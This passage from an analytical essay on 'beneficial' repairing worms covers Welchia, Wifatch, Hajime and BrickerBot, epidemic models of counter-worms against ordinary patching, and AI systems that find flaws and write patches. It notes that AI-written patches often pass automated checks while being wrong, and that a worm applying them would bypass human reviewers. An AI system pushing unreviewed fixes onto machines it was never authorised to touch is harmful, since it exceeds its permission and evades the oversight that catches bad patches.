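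Half the network is the safest figure, though other accounts give higher ones. *Navy command engages info warfare campaign* says that Welchia disrupted about two-thirds of some 100,000 computers. Within days of the outbreak, Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, relayed a report that three-quarters of the network was unusable, and said this should be "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. "Unusable" seems too strong, because officials said in Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) that the network had not fully crashed and that people could still use the programs on their own desktops. The reports may also be counting different things, since a computer can have a slow connection without having the worm.

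Most of this harm came from the search for new machines to infect. According to Weaver and Ellis, Blaster scanned at a low rate with ordinary traffic, but Welchia's faulty scanner flooded the local network with probes. An infected computer could cut off others on the same network, so much of the harm fell on people whose machines Welchia never entered or repaired.

The Navy had little need for Welchia's repair. Its antivirus software already recognised Blaster and had kept it out. The Navy had spent the month since Microsoft's announcement testing the patch, because earlier patches had caused trouble, and was preparing to install it that week. Welchia got in because it was new. *Navy investigates NMCI's Welchia outbreak* (French, 2003) cites an official who said the worm reached the network only hours before antivirus companies had an update that could detect it. The Navy then sent that update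 to every workstation from a central system, which could also have delivered Microsoft's patch, and had contained the worm by Wednesday morning.

Welchia arrived a few days before the Navy's own patch, so it could have saved the Navy only those few days of risk. Because of the worm, the Navy lost about two days of normal service, and a contractor, a software company and two naval commands had to work on the clean-up. A defender of Welchia could fairly reply that the Navy had left a known hole open for a month, and that a more hostile worm might have found it first. Captain Chris Christopher, one of the network's senior officials, partly agreed. He said that caution is usually right but sometimes isn't, and that he would have hurried had he known what was coming.

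Welchia also forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand at airports across the country and affected its call centre in Toronto, according to Associated Press' *Computer virus hinders Air Canada operations*. It did not affect the systems that handled flight operations, a spokeswoman said in The Irish Times' *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters*. Most flights that Tuesday left 25 minutes late, according to a Canadian news report reposted to NANOG (2003), a mailing list for network operators. That delay is hard to attribute to Welchia alone, because the report gives "viruses", in the plural, as the cause, and Air Canada was also short of staff after layoffs and still recovering from the blackout that had hit Toronto the week before.

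In Kentucky, Welchia got into hundreds and perhaps thousands of state computers and interfered with vehicle registration, Medicaid, food stamps and child support. Rodney Murphy, of the governor's technology office, told CBS News that the worm did no real harm to the PCs themselves. However, its scanning could slow a workstation so badly that it was practically unusable. Vincent Weafer of the security company Symantec said the traffic was making it harder for administrators to clean up after Blaster, the worm Welchia was meant to remove. In September the State Department found Welchia on its network and shut the network down for nine hours to remove it.

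Welchia's author never came forward, and sources disagree about whether the author meant well. CBS News compared the worm to an "Internet avenger", and its expiry date suggests that the author did not intend to keep control of the machines. But Weaver and Ellis say that Welchia opened a back door and patched machines to avoid infecting them twice and to remove a competing worm that made them unstable.

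It is also unclear how much good Welchia did. It must have patched many home and office computers whose owners would have taken months to do so, and the argument for a repairing worm is about these owners. Their computers were then safe from Blaster and any other worm that used the same flaw. But an owner whose PC stopped its unexplained restarts had nothing to report to a newspaper, while passengers stranded at an airport did, so the published accounts measure the damage and the benefit can only be guessed.

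The damage may have been partly a programming mistake that slower scanning might have avoided, since Blaster itself scanned gently. But the author could hardly have tested the scanner on anything like the Navy's network before release, and had no way to correct it afterwards. When the Navy's connections failed, the worm's expiry date was still more than four months away.

### Devices with factory passwords

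In 2008 Seltzer predicted that somebody would eventually make another serious attempt at a repair worm, working in secret like a superhero, and that innocent people would get hurt. He also doubted that the benefit would last, because many owners of newly cleaned computers would soon infect them again. The attempts that came several years later involved home routers, cameras and video recorders, which had no screen and often no one looking after them.

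Many of these devices left the factory with the same well-known password and accepted logins over Telnet, an old service for controlling a machine remotely, so anyone who tried that password could take them over. A worm needed only a list of common passwords to get in, so writing one to repair the devices took no more skill than writing one to attack them.

Linux.Wifatch was active by November 2014. It logged in to devices that had weak or factory-set passwords and deleted hostile programs. The infected devices formed a peer-to-peer network, with no central server, through which they received descriptions of new hostile programs. Wifatch also shut off Telnet and left a message asking the owner to change the password and update the device. Symantec, which analysed it in 2015, estimated that it had infected tens of thousands of devices and saw no sign that anyone had used them for an attack.

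That October the White Team, the group that wrote Wifatch, published its source code under an open licence. They said the idea had come from a paper about the Carna botnet, whose anonymous creator had used devices with factory passwords to survey the internet. Publishing the code let outsiders check what Wifatch did, which was hard to do with Butler's worm, but it gave camera owners no way to refuse the worm. Of the worms released to make repairs, Wifatch has the best claim to have done more good than harm, but that claim depends mostly on the lack of complaints, and nobody tracked the devices to find out how many stayed clean.

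Hajime appeared in October 2016 and competed for devices with Mirai, a hostile worm that was taking them over to knock websites offline. Estimates of Hajime's size the following spring ranged from tens of thousands of devices to about 300,000, with many in Iran, Brazil and Vietnam. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), a paper about a language model, reproduces a news story from the time as sample text. According to the story, Hajime was spreading faster than its hostile rivals and displayed a message from its author: "Just a white hat, securing some systems." A white hat is a hacker who looks for security holes in order to fix them.

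Grange, the Symantec researcher quoted in the story, had doubts about Hajime. It carried no attack code, but it installed its own back door, and owners had only the author's word about how it would be used. The author could have switched the network from protection to attack without breaking into any more devices.

According to the story, switching a vulnerable device off usually clears the infection, which weakens the case for Hajime a good deal. If Hajime reaches a camera before Mirai does and blocks the way in, a later power cut still removes both Hajime and its protection. The camera restarts with the factory password, and the next worm to find it can infect it. To keep such devices safe, Hajime has to go on scanning and reinfecting them for as long as they exist. Welchia, by contrast, installed a permanent patch, so it could delete itself without undoing its work.

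BrickerBot permanently kept devices out of botnets by destroying them. The security company Radware found it in April 2017, when it attacked one of the company's honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract intruders) 1,895 times in four days. It guessed the device's Telnet password, corrupted its storage, deleted its files and cut its internet connection. This left the device a "brick", unable to join a botnet and usually unusable for anything else.

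BrickerBot belongs here because of its purpose, although it is doubtful whether it counts as a worm. It ruined the storage of the devices it attacked, which left them unable to pass on copies, so the attacks had to come from machines it left working. Its author, who used the name Janitor, retired it that December. By his own count, it had disabled more than ten million devices. If that is even roughly right, he imposed a large cost on people who had only bought a cheap camera and plugged it in. Many of them presumably assumed the camera had broken and bought another, possibly with the same factory password.

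In 2018 a Russian-speaking server administrator who called himself Alexey did similar work without writing a worm. The Latvian company MikroTik had issued a patch that April for a flaw that let strangers obtain its routers' passwords. Many owners had not installed it, and criminals were using their routers to make money. ZDNet reported in October that Alexey had been logging in to unpatched routers and adding a rule that blocked connections from outside the owner's local network. He left a note that explained the flaw and gave the address of a chat channel for questions. He said he had done this on more than 100,000 routers.

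About 50 owners contacted Alexey. A few thanked him, but most were angry. Fifty replies from 100,000 routers are weak evidence of what the typical owner thought. The other owners may have been grateful, indifferent or unaware of the note. Some of the anger was probably practical as well as a matter of principle, since an owner who managed a router from another town would have been locked out. Alexey did not install MikroTik's patch, so the flaw remained behind the new rule.

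If his count is right, he alone reached about as many routers as there were computers on the Navy's whole network, without using a self-replicating program. He could stop at any time and keep a list of the routers he had changed in case he needed to undo something. This is good evidence for Bontchev's objection that a non-replicating program could do the same job.

### What the cases have in common

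| Case | Intended benefit | Measured benefit | Measured harm | Could the author stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler's worm, 1998 | Remove ADM and patch BIND | Unknown | A back door on each repaired machine | Unknown |
| Cheese, 2001 | Shut the back door that Lion had opened | Unknown | Extra scanning traffic | No; each copy ran until somebody killed it |
| Code Green, 2001 | Repair servers infected with Code Red | None; no confirmed release | None confirmed | Not once others had the code |
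| Welchia, 2003 | Remove Blaster and install Microsoft's patch | Unknown | About 50,000 Navy PCs slowed; disruption at Air Canada and in Kentucky | Only through an expiry date months away |
| Wifatch, 2014–15 | Remove hostile programs and shut off Telnet | Tens of thousands of devices reached; lasting protection unknown | None known | Perhaps, through its peer-to-peer network |
| Hajime, from 2016 | Keep Mirai out | Unknown; protection usually ended when the device lost power | A back door on each device | Perhaps, through its back door |
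| BrickerBot, 2017 | Keep weak devices out of botnets | More than ten million disabled, by its author's count | The same devices, lost to their owners | Yes, but the devices stayed broken |
| MikroTik routers, 2018 | Block outside access to unpatched routers | More than 100,000 routers, by his own count | Complaints from most of about 50 owners | Yes; he entered each router himself |

Except in BrickerBot's case, most of the measured harm came from scanning. This harm is also the easiest to measure, because an overloaded network affects everyone on it at once. It results from searching for machines rather than repairing them, so a worm with a flawless patch and a bad scanner would still have stopped the Navy's e-mail.

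A payload can do harm even when it works as intended, and BrickerBot's was meant to. Welchia restarted every computer it patched, which is a minor annoyance at home but could be serious on a machine running something important. Weaver and Ellis point out that if the original infection leaves a critical computer stable, a restart may hurt its owner more than the infection would have. Payloads can also install back doors, and the harm from these depends on whether anybody uses them. Barber adds that an administrator rebuilding a server follows a written list of patches, which won't include a patch installed by a worm, so the hole can come back.

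Poor targeting means running the program on a machine that should have been left alone. Cheese sent commands to computers that Lion might never have touched. BrickerBot destroyed devices that had weak passwords, whether or not anyone had hijacked them. Welchia's targeting looks better, since every machine it entered had the flaw. But a scan for a flaw cannot show whether the machine is a dentist's server or a Navy workstation, or whether its owner is already testing the patch and plans to install it within days.

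These cases are not enough to establish how often a repairing worm succeeds. There are only a handful, from different periods, and most of the programs' authors were anonymous. None is known to have tested a program on a varied set of machines before releasing it, so the failures may be due as much to hasty work by people in hiding as to the nature of repairing worms. The numbers for BrickerBot and the MikroTik routers come from the people who had most reason to exaggerate them. Even a trustworthy count of repairs would not show how many of those machines an attacker would otherwise have taken over before their owners fixed them, which matters most. To estimate that, someone would have to track repaired machines alongside similar ones that the worm had missed.

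The known repair worms are a biased sample. Administrators found Cheese because it filled their logs, and Welchia because it stopped their networks. If a worm had scanned slowly, patched a dentist's server overnight and then deleted itself, nobody would have had a reason to write about it. If it had corrupted the appointment records, it might also have gone unnoticed, because the practice would probably have blamed the server.

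## Whether a spreading repair is faster than an ordinary update

Nobody measured how quickly the released worms repaired machines, or compared them with an ordinary update on similar machines. Most of the evidence on speed therefore comes from mathematical models, many borrowed from epidemiology. Their results depend heavily on whether a hostile worm is already spreading when the repair begins.

### The growth equation

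Let N be the number of machines with the flaw, and I the number that carry the worm after t hours. Let β (beta) be the number of machines that one copy infects per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still free. As the worm spreads, a copy that picks a vulnerable machine at random finds a free one with probability (N − I)/N. Together, the I copies add new infections at the rate

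dI/dt = β × I × (N − I)/N

where dI/dt is the number of newly infected machines per hour. This is the logistic equation, and its graph is the stretched S described earlier. If the worm starts from I₀ copies, the solution is

I(t) = N / (1 + (N/I₀ − 1) × e^(−βt))

A worm that starts from one copy infects half the machines after about (ln N)/β hours, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Shakkottai and Srikant, in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, apply this to a worm like Code Red, which had about 360,000 machines to infect and a β of 1.8 per hour. The natural logarithm of 360,000 is 12.8, and dividing by 1.8 gives about seven hours. They conclude that a patching scheme that takes longer than that to reach most machines is practically useless against such a worm. If ten times as many machines had the flaw, the worm would need only about an hour and a quarter more.

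β is an average over very unequal copies. Wang, Chen and Chen (2010), in *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure*, calculated that half of all infected machines never infect another one, and that more than 98% infect five or fewer. By their formula, the average machine in an outbreak of Code Red's size is only about twelve steps of copying away from the first.

A beneficial worm with the same β would follow the same curve. With no rival, it would reach 99% of the vulnerable machines in just under ten hours, while the median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to finish patching a flaw. The two figures measure different things, because organisations spend most of the 43 days testing the patch, scheduling it, or putting it off. The worm saves that time by not waiting for the owner to decide, and any automatic update that installs itself without waiting saves it too.

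### Starting late

Now suppose that a hostile worm is already loose and someone releases a beneficial worm to beat it to the remaining machines. Let H be the number of hostile copies and B the number of beneficial ones. Both worms have the same β, and neither can enter a machine that the other holds. They compete for the same free machines, N − H − B, so

dH/dt = β × H × (N − H − B)/N

dB/dt = β × B × (N − H − B)/N

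At every moment both populations grow by the same percentage, so the ratio of beneficial to hostile copies never changes. If the beneficial worm starts with 10 copies against 1,000 hostile ones, it will hold about 1% of the machines when the free ones run out. Code Red would have had 1,000 copies a little under four hours after its release, when it had infected fewer than 0.3% of the machines it could reach.

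Weaver and Ellis found much the same in a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines. They released the beneficial worm from a single machine once the hostile worm had infected 30 machines, or 0.01% of the total. In the median of 100 runs, the beneficial worm saved fewer than 3% of the machines, close to the one in 31, or 3.2%, that the fixed ratio predicts. When they waited until the hostile worm had infected 0.1% or more, the beneficial worm made a negligible difference. Even if two equal worms were released at the same moment, half the machines would be lost.

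At the chosen scanning speed, the hostile worm would take about four minutes on average to reach its thirtieth machine. In that time somebody would have to notice the worm, work out which flaw it uses, and write and release a beneficial worm that exploits the same flaw.

A beneficial worm can do better if it spreads faster or removes the hostile worm. If it spreads γ times as fast as the hostile worm but cannot displace it, its population grows by the hostile worm's growth factor raised to the power γ. With γ = 2, for example, the beneficial worm multiplies ten-thousandfold while the hostile one multiplies a hundredfold. If it can also remove the hostile worm, it can spread to every machine it does not already hold, and it eventually takes them all. The table shows these cases for a network of Code Red's size, again with 10 beneficial copies against 1,000 hostile ones.

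| Beneficial worm | Most machines the hostile worm holds at once | Hostile worm's final share |
|---|---|---|
| Same speed, cannot remove its rival | 356,000 (99%) | 99% |
| Twice as fast, cannot remove its rival | 146,000 (41%) | 41% |
| Same speed, removes its rival | 295,000 (82%) | None |
| Twice as fast, removes its rival | 57,000 (16%) | None |

In the third row, the beneficial worm removes the hostile worm completely, but only after the hostile worm has taken over four-fifths of the network. Cleaning up overnight still prevents the attack if the hostile worm is building a botnet to use next week. If it encrypts or wipes files on arrival, as NotPetya did, most of the damage is done before the beneficial worm gets there.

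Neither advantage is easy to obtain. Anything that makes one worm faster can usually make another faster too, so Weaver and Ellis think it best to assume equal speeds. To remove a rival, a worm must get into machines the rival already controls, and intruders often close the hole they used. Slammer and Witty, two fast worms of the early 2000s, shut out competitors by accident because they left the program they had attacked unable to accept a second infection. A beneficial worm would then need a different flaw in the same machine, or a flaw in the hostile worm.

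### Servers and willing peers

A counter-worm also has to be faster than ways of sending out a patch that involve no break-ins. Shakkottai and Srikant compared two. In the first, a fixed set of servers hands out patches at a constant rate, so the number of patched machines rises in a straight line while the worm grows exponentially. They simulated servers that could patch about 14,000 machines an hour. Infections peaked at about 230,000, and clearing the worm took about 25 hours. (They also mention that owners patched only about 15,000 machines in eight hours during the real outbreak. At that much lower rate, clearing it would have taken about eight days.)

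In the second, every patched machine can pass the patch on to others. This is peer-to-peer distribution, the method of file-sharing systems such as BitTorrent. If P is the number of patched machines, then

dP/dt = γ × β × P × (N − P)/N

This is the logistic equation again, with patches in place of infections. γ is the ratio of the patch's speed to the worm's. The patch also removes the worm from infected machines. The simulation began with 10 patched machines and 25 infected ones. With γ at 1, infections peaked at about 110,000 and the outbreak ended in about 14 hours. With γ at 2, infections peaked at about 1,800, or 0.5% of the machines, and the outbreak ended in just over five hours.

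The patch succeeded partly because it began to spread when the worm had infected only 25 machines. While infections stay well below the size of the network, their peak is proportional to the number of machines infected at the start. Starting with 250 would raise the peak to about 18,000. The simulation also assumed that every machine subscribes to the patching service and hears about the patch almost at once.

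Shakkottai and Srikant say their peer-to-peer equations can represent either a patching worm that breaks into machines or a network of machines that ask one another for the patch. The two produce identical curves at the same value of γ. The exponential speed therefore comes from letting each repaired machine help repair others, which doesn't require breaking into machines.

Their verdict that fixed servers are "woefully inadequate" has become less convincing because it assumes servers with very little capacity. In *Planet Scale Software Updates* (2006), Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues studied Microsoft's Windows Update service, using billions of requests from about 300 million computers. On one day in January 2006, its servers received requests from 117 million different internet addresses, an average of nearly five million an hour. Checking for a patch takes much less capacity than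 downloading one, but Windows Update still operated on a far larger scale than a service that can patch only 14,000 machines an hour.

The main delay was the wait for computers to check for updates. Each one checked every 18 to 22 hours, or a few minutes after its owner switched it on if a check was overdue. About 80% of the addresses seen over three days appeared on the first day. Only about 20% of the computers were always online and so able to receive a patch as soon as Microsoft released it. Computers that are switched off would delay a worm too, because it cannot enter them.

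By the end of the day Microsoft released one security patch, fewer than 20% of Windows Update users still needed it. More than 90% of the computers generally had every security patch. The sample leaves out the hardest cases, machines that never contact Windows Update, such as the dentist's server, but it does show how much automatic installation can achieve. Among the computers that came to download Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which turned automatic updating on by default, fewer than 5% already had the latest patches.

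A daily check is still much too slow once a worm like Code Red is running. Vojnović and Ganesh (2005), in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, found that the number of machines eventually infected grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patching rate. For a simplified calculation, suppose each machine has the same chance of receiving the patch in any given hour, and the average wait is w hours. The share of machines still open to infection then shrinks steadily, and the worm can multiply by at most e^(β × w) before it runs out of them. With Code Red's β of 1.8, the worm can multiply about sixfold if the average wait is one hour, 37-fold if it is two hours, and about 1,300-fold if it is four. The journal version, *On the race of worms, alerts, and patches* (2008), concludes that even worms that scan at random require very fast patching.

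Passing patches between peers can reduce the load on the servers, but how much depends on how long people stay connected. Gkantsidis and colleagues assumed that home users upload at a quarter of their download speed. If users disconnected as soon as they had the patch, sharing reduced the servers' load about as much as internet providers' existing stored copies of popular files did, which was roughly 20%. If each user stayed long enough to upload as much data as they had downloaded, the load fell below 10% of its original level. However, pairing users at random doubles the traffic between internet providers' networks. Pairing users who are close together can cut that traffic by more than a factor of ten.

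The same group later studied how to reach a given share of machines with as few probes as possible when nobody has a list of them. In *Sampling Strategies for Epidemic-Style Information Dissemination*, Vojnović, Gupta and colleagues (2008) found that probing addresses uniformly at random is far from the best method. New Scientist reported this as a plan for friendly worms that would spread software fixes, and Schneier called it "a stupid idea". The researchers then stated in a notice added to their paper that the work was basic research and that Microsoft had no current plans to use it in products.

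Their result matters for a repairing worm. Welchia did most of its damage by searching for machines, so a worm that needed fewer probes would be less disruptive as well as faster. But it would also help someone writing a hostile worm, so neither side gains a lasting advantage. The paper defines a "susceptible" machine as one that is interested in receiving the information, which describes a willing peer better than a stranger's computer.

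### Alerts that machines check for themselves

All of these methods need a patch, which takes time to write and may not exist when a worm appears. *Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that spreads a warning first. Some machines run software that detects when an incoming message is taking control of a program. When one of these machines detects an attack, it produces an alert containing enough evidence for another machine to confirm that the flaw is real. Each machine that receives the alert tests the evidence on a sealed-off copy of the program. If the test confirms the flaw, the machine builds a filter that blocks the attack, and the original program keeps running behind the filter.

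Machines don't have to trust the sender, because a false alert fails the test. The filter also works against a flaw the vendor doesn't know about. But it leaves the flaw in place, so the machine still needs a patch eventually.

The researchers built a prototype and tested it on three real worms. The detector took 18 milliseconds to produce an alert for Slammer and about 2.7 seconds for Code Red. Checking an alert took less than a tenth of a second for each worm. They then used these timings to simulate outbreaks among half a million machines. When one in every thousand susceptible machines was a detector, each worm infected fewer than 5% of the vulnerable machines, even when infected machines flooded the network with false alerts to slow down the real ones. Once a worm had hit a detector, the alert reached almost every vulnerable machine in about 2.5 seconds.

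Slammer infected more than 90% of its targets within ten minutes, so a system that can contain it must be fast. In the simulation, Slammer had 75,000 susceptible machines, about 75 of which were detectors. On average, it would hit about a thousand machines before it reached a detector. By then it would have infected a little over 1% of the total, and the alert would overtake it within seconds.

The alert starts later than the worm but outpaces it because it does not have to search for machines. Participating machines already know their neighbours, and an alert needs only about five steps to cross the network, while Slammer sends most of its probes to addresses where there is nothing to infect. Protection weakened when a worm spread eight times as fast as Slammer, when checking an alert took a full second, or when the outbreak began from 10,000 machines at once. It also depends on owners having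 installed Vigilante beforehand.

In the same year, Goldenberg, Shavitt and colleagues described a similar use of decoy computers in *Distributive immunization of networks against viruses using the 'honey pot' architecture*. They wanted the cure to spread as an epidemic of its own, but recognised that such a cure is "bound to lag behind the virus". They therefore proposed giving it a separate network that the virus could not use. A decoy, or honeypot, would catch the virus, analyse it automatically and send a countermeasure through this network, so that the cure could get ahead of the virus and start spreading from many places.

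According to press coverage that Schneier quoted, if honeypots made up 0.4% of a network of 50,000 computers, the virus would infect 5% of the network before the cure stopped it. In a network of 200 million with the same proportion of honeypots, it would infect only 0.001%. These percentages amount to 2,500 and 2,000 computers, so the cure stops the virus after about the same number of infections in both cases. The larger network also needs 800,000 honeypots, which somebody has to run. An expert whom BioEd Online quoted raised that problem, and warned that virus writers might find a way to attack the private network itself.

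Schneier took the scheme for another benevolent worm. Eran Shir, one of its designers, replied under Schneier's post that it would distribute neither a worm nor a patch, but a small data file describing the virus. Weaver, in the same discussion, thought the simulations added little, because it was already obvious that such a system would work if somebody solved the engineering problems. He also read the system as consensual, and argued that anything meant to outrun a worm pretty much has to be. He bet he could easily send a signature around the internet in under ten seconds through an existing commercial delivery network.

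### A worm that asks first

*Ethics in rotten apples* (Bonacina, Echegoyen and colleagues, 2023) models a slower counter-worm for devices such as cameras and light bulbs. It enters through the same flaw as the hostile worm, then lies dormant and prompts the owner to update the device. If the owner does not respond in time, it becomes active, spreads to other devices and installs the update itself. The model, built during a workshop in June 2023, puts every device in one of seven states.

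| State | What is on the device | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| V | Neither worm; the flaw is open | Either worm can enter |
| B | The hostile worm, which spreads | The beneficial worm can enter, leading to D_B |
| D | The beneficial worm, dormant | The owner updates (P), the worm activates (W), or the hostile worm enters (D_B) |
| D_B | Both worms; only the hostile one spreads | The owner updates (P), or the beneficial worm activates (W_B) |
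| W | The beneficial worm, active and spreading | It installs the update (P), or the hostile worm enters (W_B) |
| W_B | Both worms, both spreading | The beneficial worm installs the update (P) |
| P | Neither worm; the flaw is closed | Nothing; the device is immune |

Four rates govern the moves between states. Both worms infect a neighbouring device at the rate β, which the researchers set to 1.1. Owners who have been prompted to update do so at the rate γ, which in this model is unrelated to the speed of patches. A dormant worm activates at the rate ε (epsilon). An active worm installs the update at the rate μ (mu), which the researchers fixed at 1 so that the other rates are relative to it.

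The equations follow from the table. For example, the share of devices in state D changes according to

dD/dt = β × V × (W + W_B) − β × D × (B + D_B + W_B) − ε × D − γ × D

where each letter stands for the share of devices in that state. The first term counts vulnerable devices that an active beneficial worm has just entered. The other three count devices that leave D because the hostile worm arrives, the beneficial worm activates, or the owner updates. Dormant copies do not appear in the first term, because a dormant worm does not spread.

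The final outcome therefore depends more on the ratio ε/γ than on either rate alone. If the hostile worm does not interfere, a dormant copy spreads with probability ε/(ε + γ). When ε equals γ, half of the copies become active and owners deal with the other half. When ε is a tenth of γ, only one copy in eleven spreads. Owners who respond quickly protect their own devices but also remove copies that would have carried the prompt to other people.

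Bonacina and colleagues ran the model on three kinds of network. On a complete network of 100 devices, each connected to all the others, the beneficial worm destroyed the botnet over a wide range of ε/γ, and the ratio mostly determined whether owners or the worm did the updating. On a random network, where any two devices have the same chance of being connected, the beneficial worm spread well enough to destroy the botnet only if ε/γ passed a threshold. On a power-law network, where most devices have few connections and a few have many, more than 20% of devices stayed in the botnet after the beneficial worm had died out, even at very high values of ε/γ.

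Some devices stay infected because the beneficial worm removes itself from every device it repairs, so a repaired device cannot pass it on. If all the neighbours of an infected camera have already been repaired, the beneficial worm has no route to the camera, which stays infected. This can hardly happen on the complete network, because every active copy can reach every device directly.

The 20% figure is not a reliable estimate for real networks. The researchers chose the power-law network to imitate devices that cluster around central access points, but they report an exponent of 10. In a pure power law that steep, devices with two connections are about a thousand times rarer than devices with one, so there are practically no hubs. The published exponent may be a misprint, or the simulated devices may have had some minimum number of connections. Either way, the result shows that the shape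 of a network can keep a beneficial worm from finishing its work, but not how often this would happen.

Waiting for owners also gave the hostile worm time to spread. When owners responded slowly, the botnet could cover almost the whole network at some point, even in runs where it later disappeared. Raising ε shortened the time it remained dangerous. The researchers conclude that the repairing worm cannot wait long for owners to act. This conflict between waiting for owners and stopping the botnet matters for the ethics of the dormant phase as well as its speed.

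The paper lists several limits of its model. Both worms use the same flaw, an update protects a device completely, and the beneficial worm never skips its dormant phase, even when it finds a hostile worm already on the device. A larger limitation for the question of speed is that the model has no automatic updates, and owners install a patch only after the beneficial worm prompts them. The model can therefore be used to compare impatient beneficial worms with patient ones, but not to show that either is faster than an ordinary update.

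### What breaking in adds

The table shows results for the four ways of distributing a fix. These results come from models with different starting points, so they show how each method behaves but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What the machine needs beforehand | Result in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Central server | Software that asks for updates | At 14,000 patches an hour, a worm like Code Red peaks at 230,000 of 360,000 machines |
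| Willing peers | Update software that can also share | At twice the worm's speed and with an early start, the peak is about 1,800 |
| Alerts that each machine checks | Software that checks alerts and builds filters | With one detector per thousand machines, under 5% infected |
| Counter-worm | Only the flaw | At equal speed and 30 machines behind, under 3% saved |

A counter-worm would do exactly as well as the willing peers if it had the same early start, spread twice as fast as the hostile worm and could remove it, because the same equations describe both. But it is less likely to have those advantages, because it has to search for each machine and break in, while a willing machine can keep a connection open in advance and accept the patch at once. Weaver and Ellis point out that a managed update system can also send the same data to all its machines at the same time, so it can in principle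 beat the fastest possible worm.

By breaking in, a worm can repair machines that other methods don't reach. The dentist's server has no working updater, doesn't run Vigilante and has no neighbours that could send it a patch. But a server that has been vulnerable for two years does not need a repair within seven hours, so exponential growth is worth much less there than when a repair has to arrive before an attack.

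A program can break into other computers without copying itself. At 200 probes a second, the rate in Weaver and Ellis's simulation, one computer would take about eight months to try all of the roughly 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses. A thousand computers under one operator's control would take about six hours. The man who changed settings on more than 100,000 MikroTik routers, by his own count, did so without a worm.

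Copying does let a worm reach machines that a search from outside would miss. Many machines sit on private networks, where a router or firewall hides them from a distant scanner. A worm that gets onto one machine inside can reach the others, as Welchia did on the Navy's network. These are the only machines for which copying and breaking in together achieve something that neither a central scanner nor an ordinary update can. The worm's author can also find out least about these machines, which may include a hospital's medical scanner that its owner has deliberately left unpatched.

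## Whether an automatic repair can be trusted on an unfamiliar machine

A repairing worm has to work safely on computers that its author has never examined. Repair involves four tasks: finding the flaw, writing a patch, showing that the patch removes the flaw without breaking anything, and installing it on a running machine that has other software and is in use for other work. AI systems are now very good at finding flaws and fairly good at writing patches. Checking a patch still takes a lot of human work, and most published tests of AI repair stop before installation.

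A worm that installs the vendor's own patch, as Welchia did, leaves the rest of the repair to the vendor. AI would matter most where no such patch exists, either because attackers found the flaw first or because the vendor has abandoned the device.

### Finding flaws and writing patches

The largest public test is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java. Seven teams' systems worked on the programs for about 143 hours without human help, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They averaged 45 minutes per submitted patch and about $152 per task.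 At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of that round's flaws and patched 25%.

According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C, the language of much of the software inside routers and medical equipment. Six is a small sample, though, and the systems patched many planted flaws in C.

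A patch can pass a competition's automatic checks and still be wrong. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoK* by giving two simple AI agents the 63 planted flaws and an input that triggered each one. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool, and a minimal patching agent. Both used a model from February 2025. Claude Code's patches passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but two human reviewers found that only 33 were properly fixed. The other agent's patches passed for 57 flaws, of which 31 were properly fixed. The model calls for both agents together cost about $340, and the human review took two person-weeks.

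Some of the bad patches hid a symptom, for example by capping the number of times a loop could run when the real fault was that it never ended. Others closed one route to the flaw and left another open. The most worrying patches for a repairing worm removed the flaw but changed what the program did. One made an archive tool rewrite the links between files as it unpacked them, when it only needed to check that they were safe. The program's tests did not cover that behaviour, so an owner would have been the first to notice.

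The teams' own systems varied widely in accuracy. By Zhang and colleagues' count, one team's patches were all correct, the winner's were 84% correct, and those of two other teams were 32% and 23% correct, mainly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two programs. A team with only half its submissions correct on a challenge lost only about 6% of its score for that challenge. Two of the leading systems stopped working partway through, and others ran out of disk space on a very large program or could not handle one with an unusual set-up. These failures came after three practice rounds, on cloud computers that the teams had configured themselves.

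Current models are much stronger and presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but the best-known tools still send their patches to people for approval. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, some to projects with millions of lines of code. In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service for fuzzing open-source programs, which means running them on generated inputs to make them crash. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that CodeMender now attaches a patch to some of the service's reports. So far it handles only memory errors in C and C++, and Google engineers look at every patch before a project receives it. Projects can opt out. Developers also review and apply the patches themselves in the commercial version, according to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases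 at machine speed*.

AI has made software repairs much faster when the code's owners make them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before. Companies using another Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software.

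Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have been slower. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in them. By 2 November the count had reached 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, some without that review, and knew of patches for 629. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic does not hear about every fix, but it attributes the low number of patches mostly to a shortage of people to check findings and design patches. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. A worm that applied AI-written patches directly would avoid this delay, but it would also bypass the people who catch bad patches.

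Judging a flaw also takes facts that the code does not contain. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* compared the severity ratings that Mythos gave 27 published flaws with those from later reviews. Fourteen of Mythos's ratings did not match, and 13 of these were too high. Mythos rated one flaw in a program called Temporal Server as critical, but the maintainers scored it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it. Mythos did not have information about how people run the program. An automatic repairer needs this kind of information too, because a service that looks dangerous and useless in the code may be how a hospital's technicians access the machine.

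### What a proof covers

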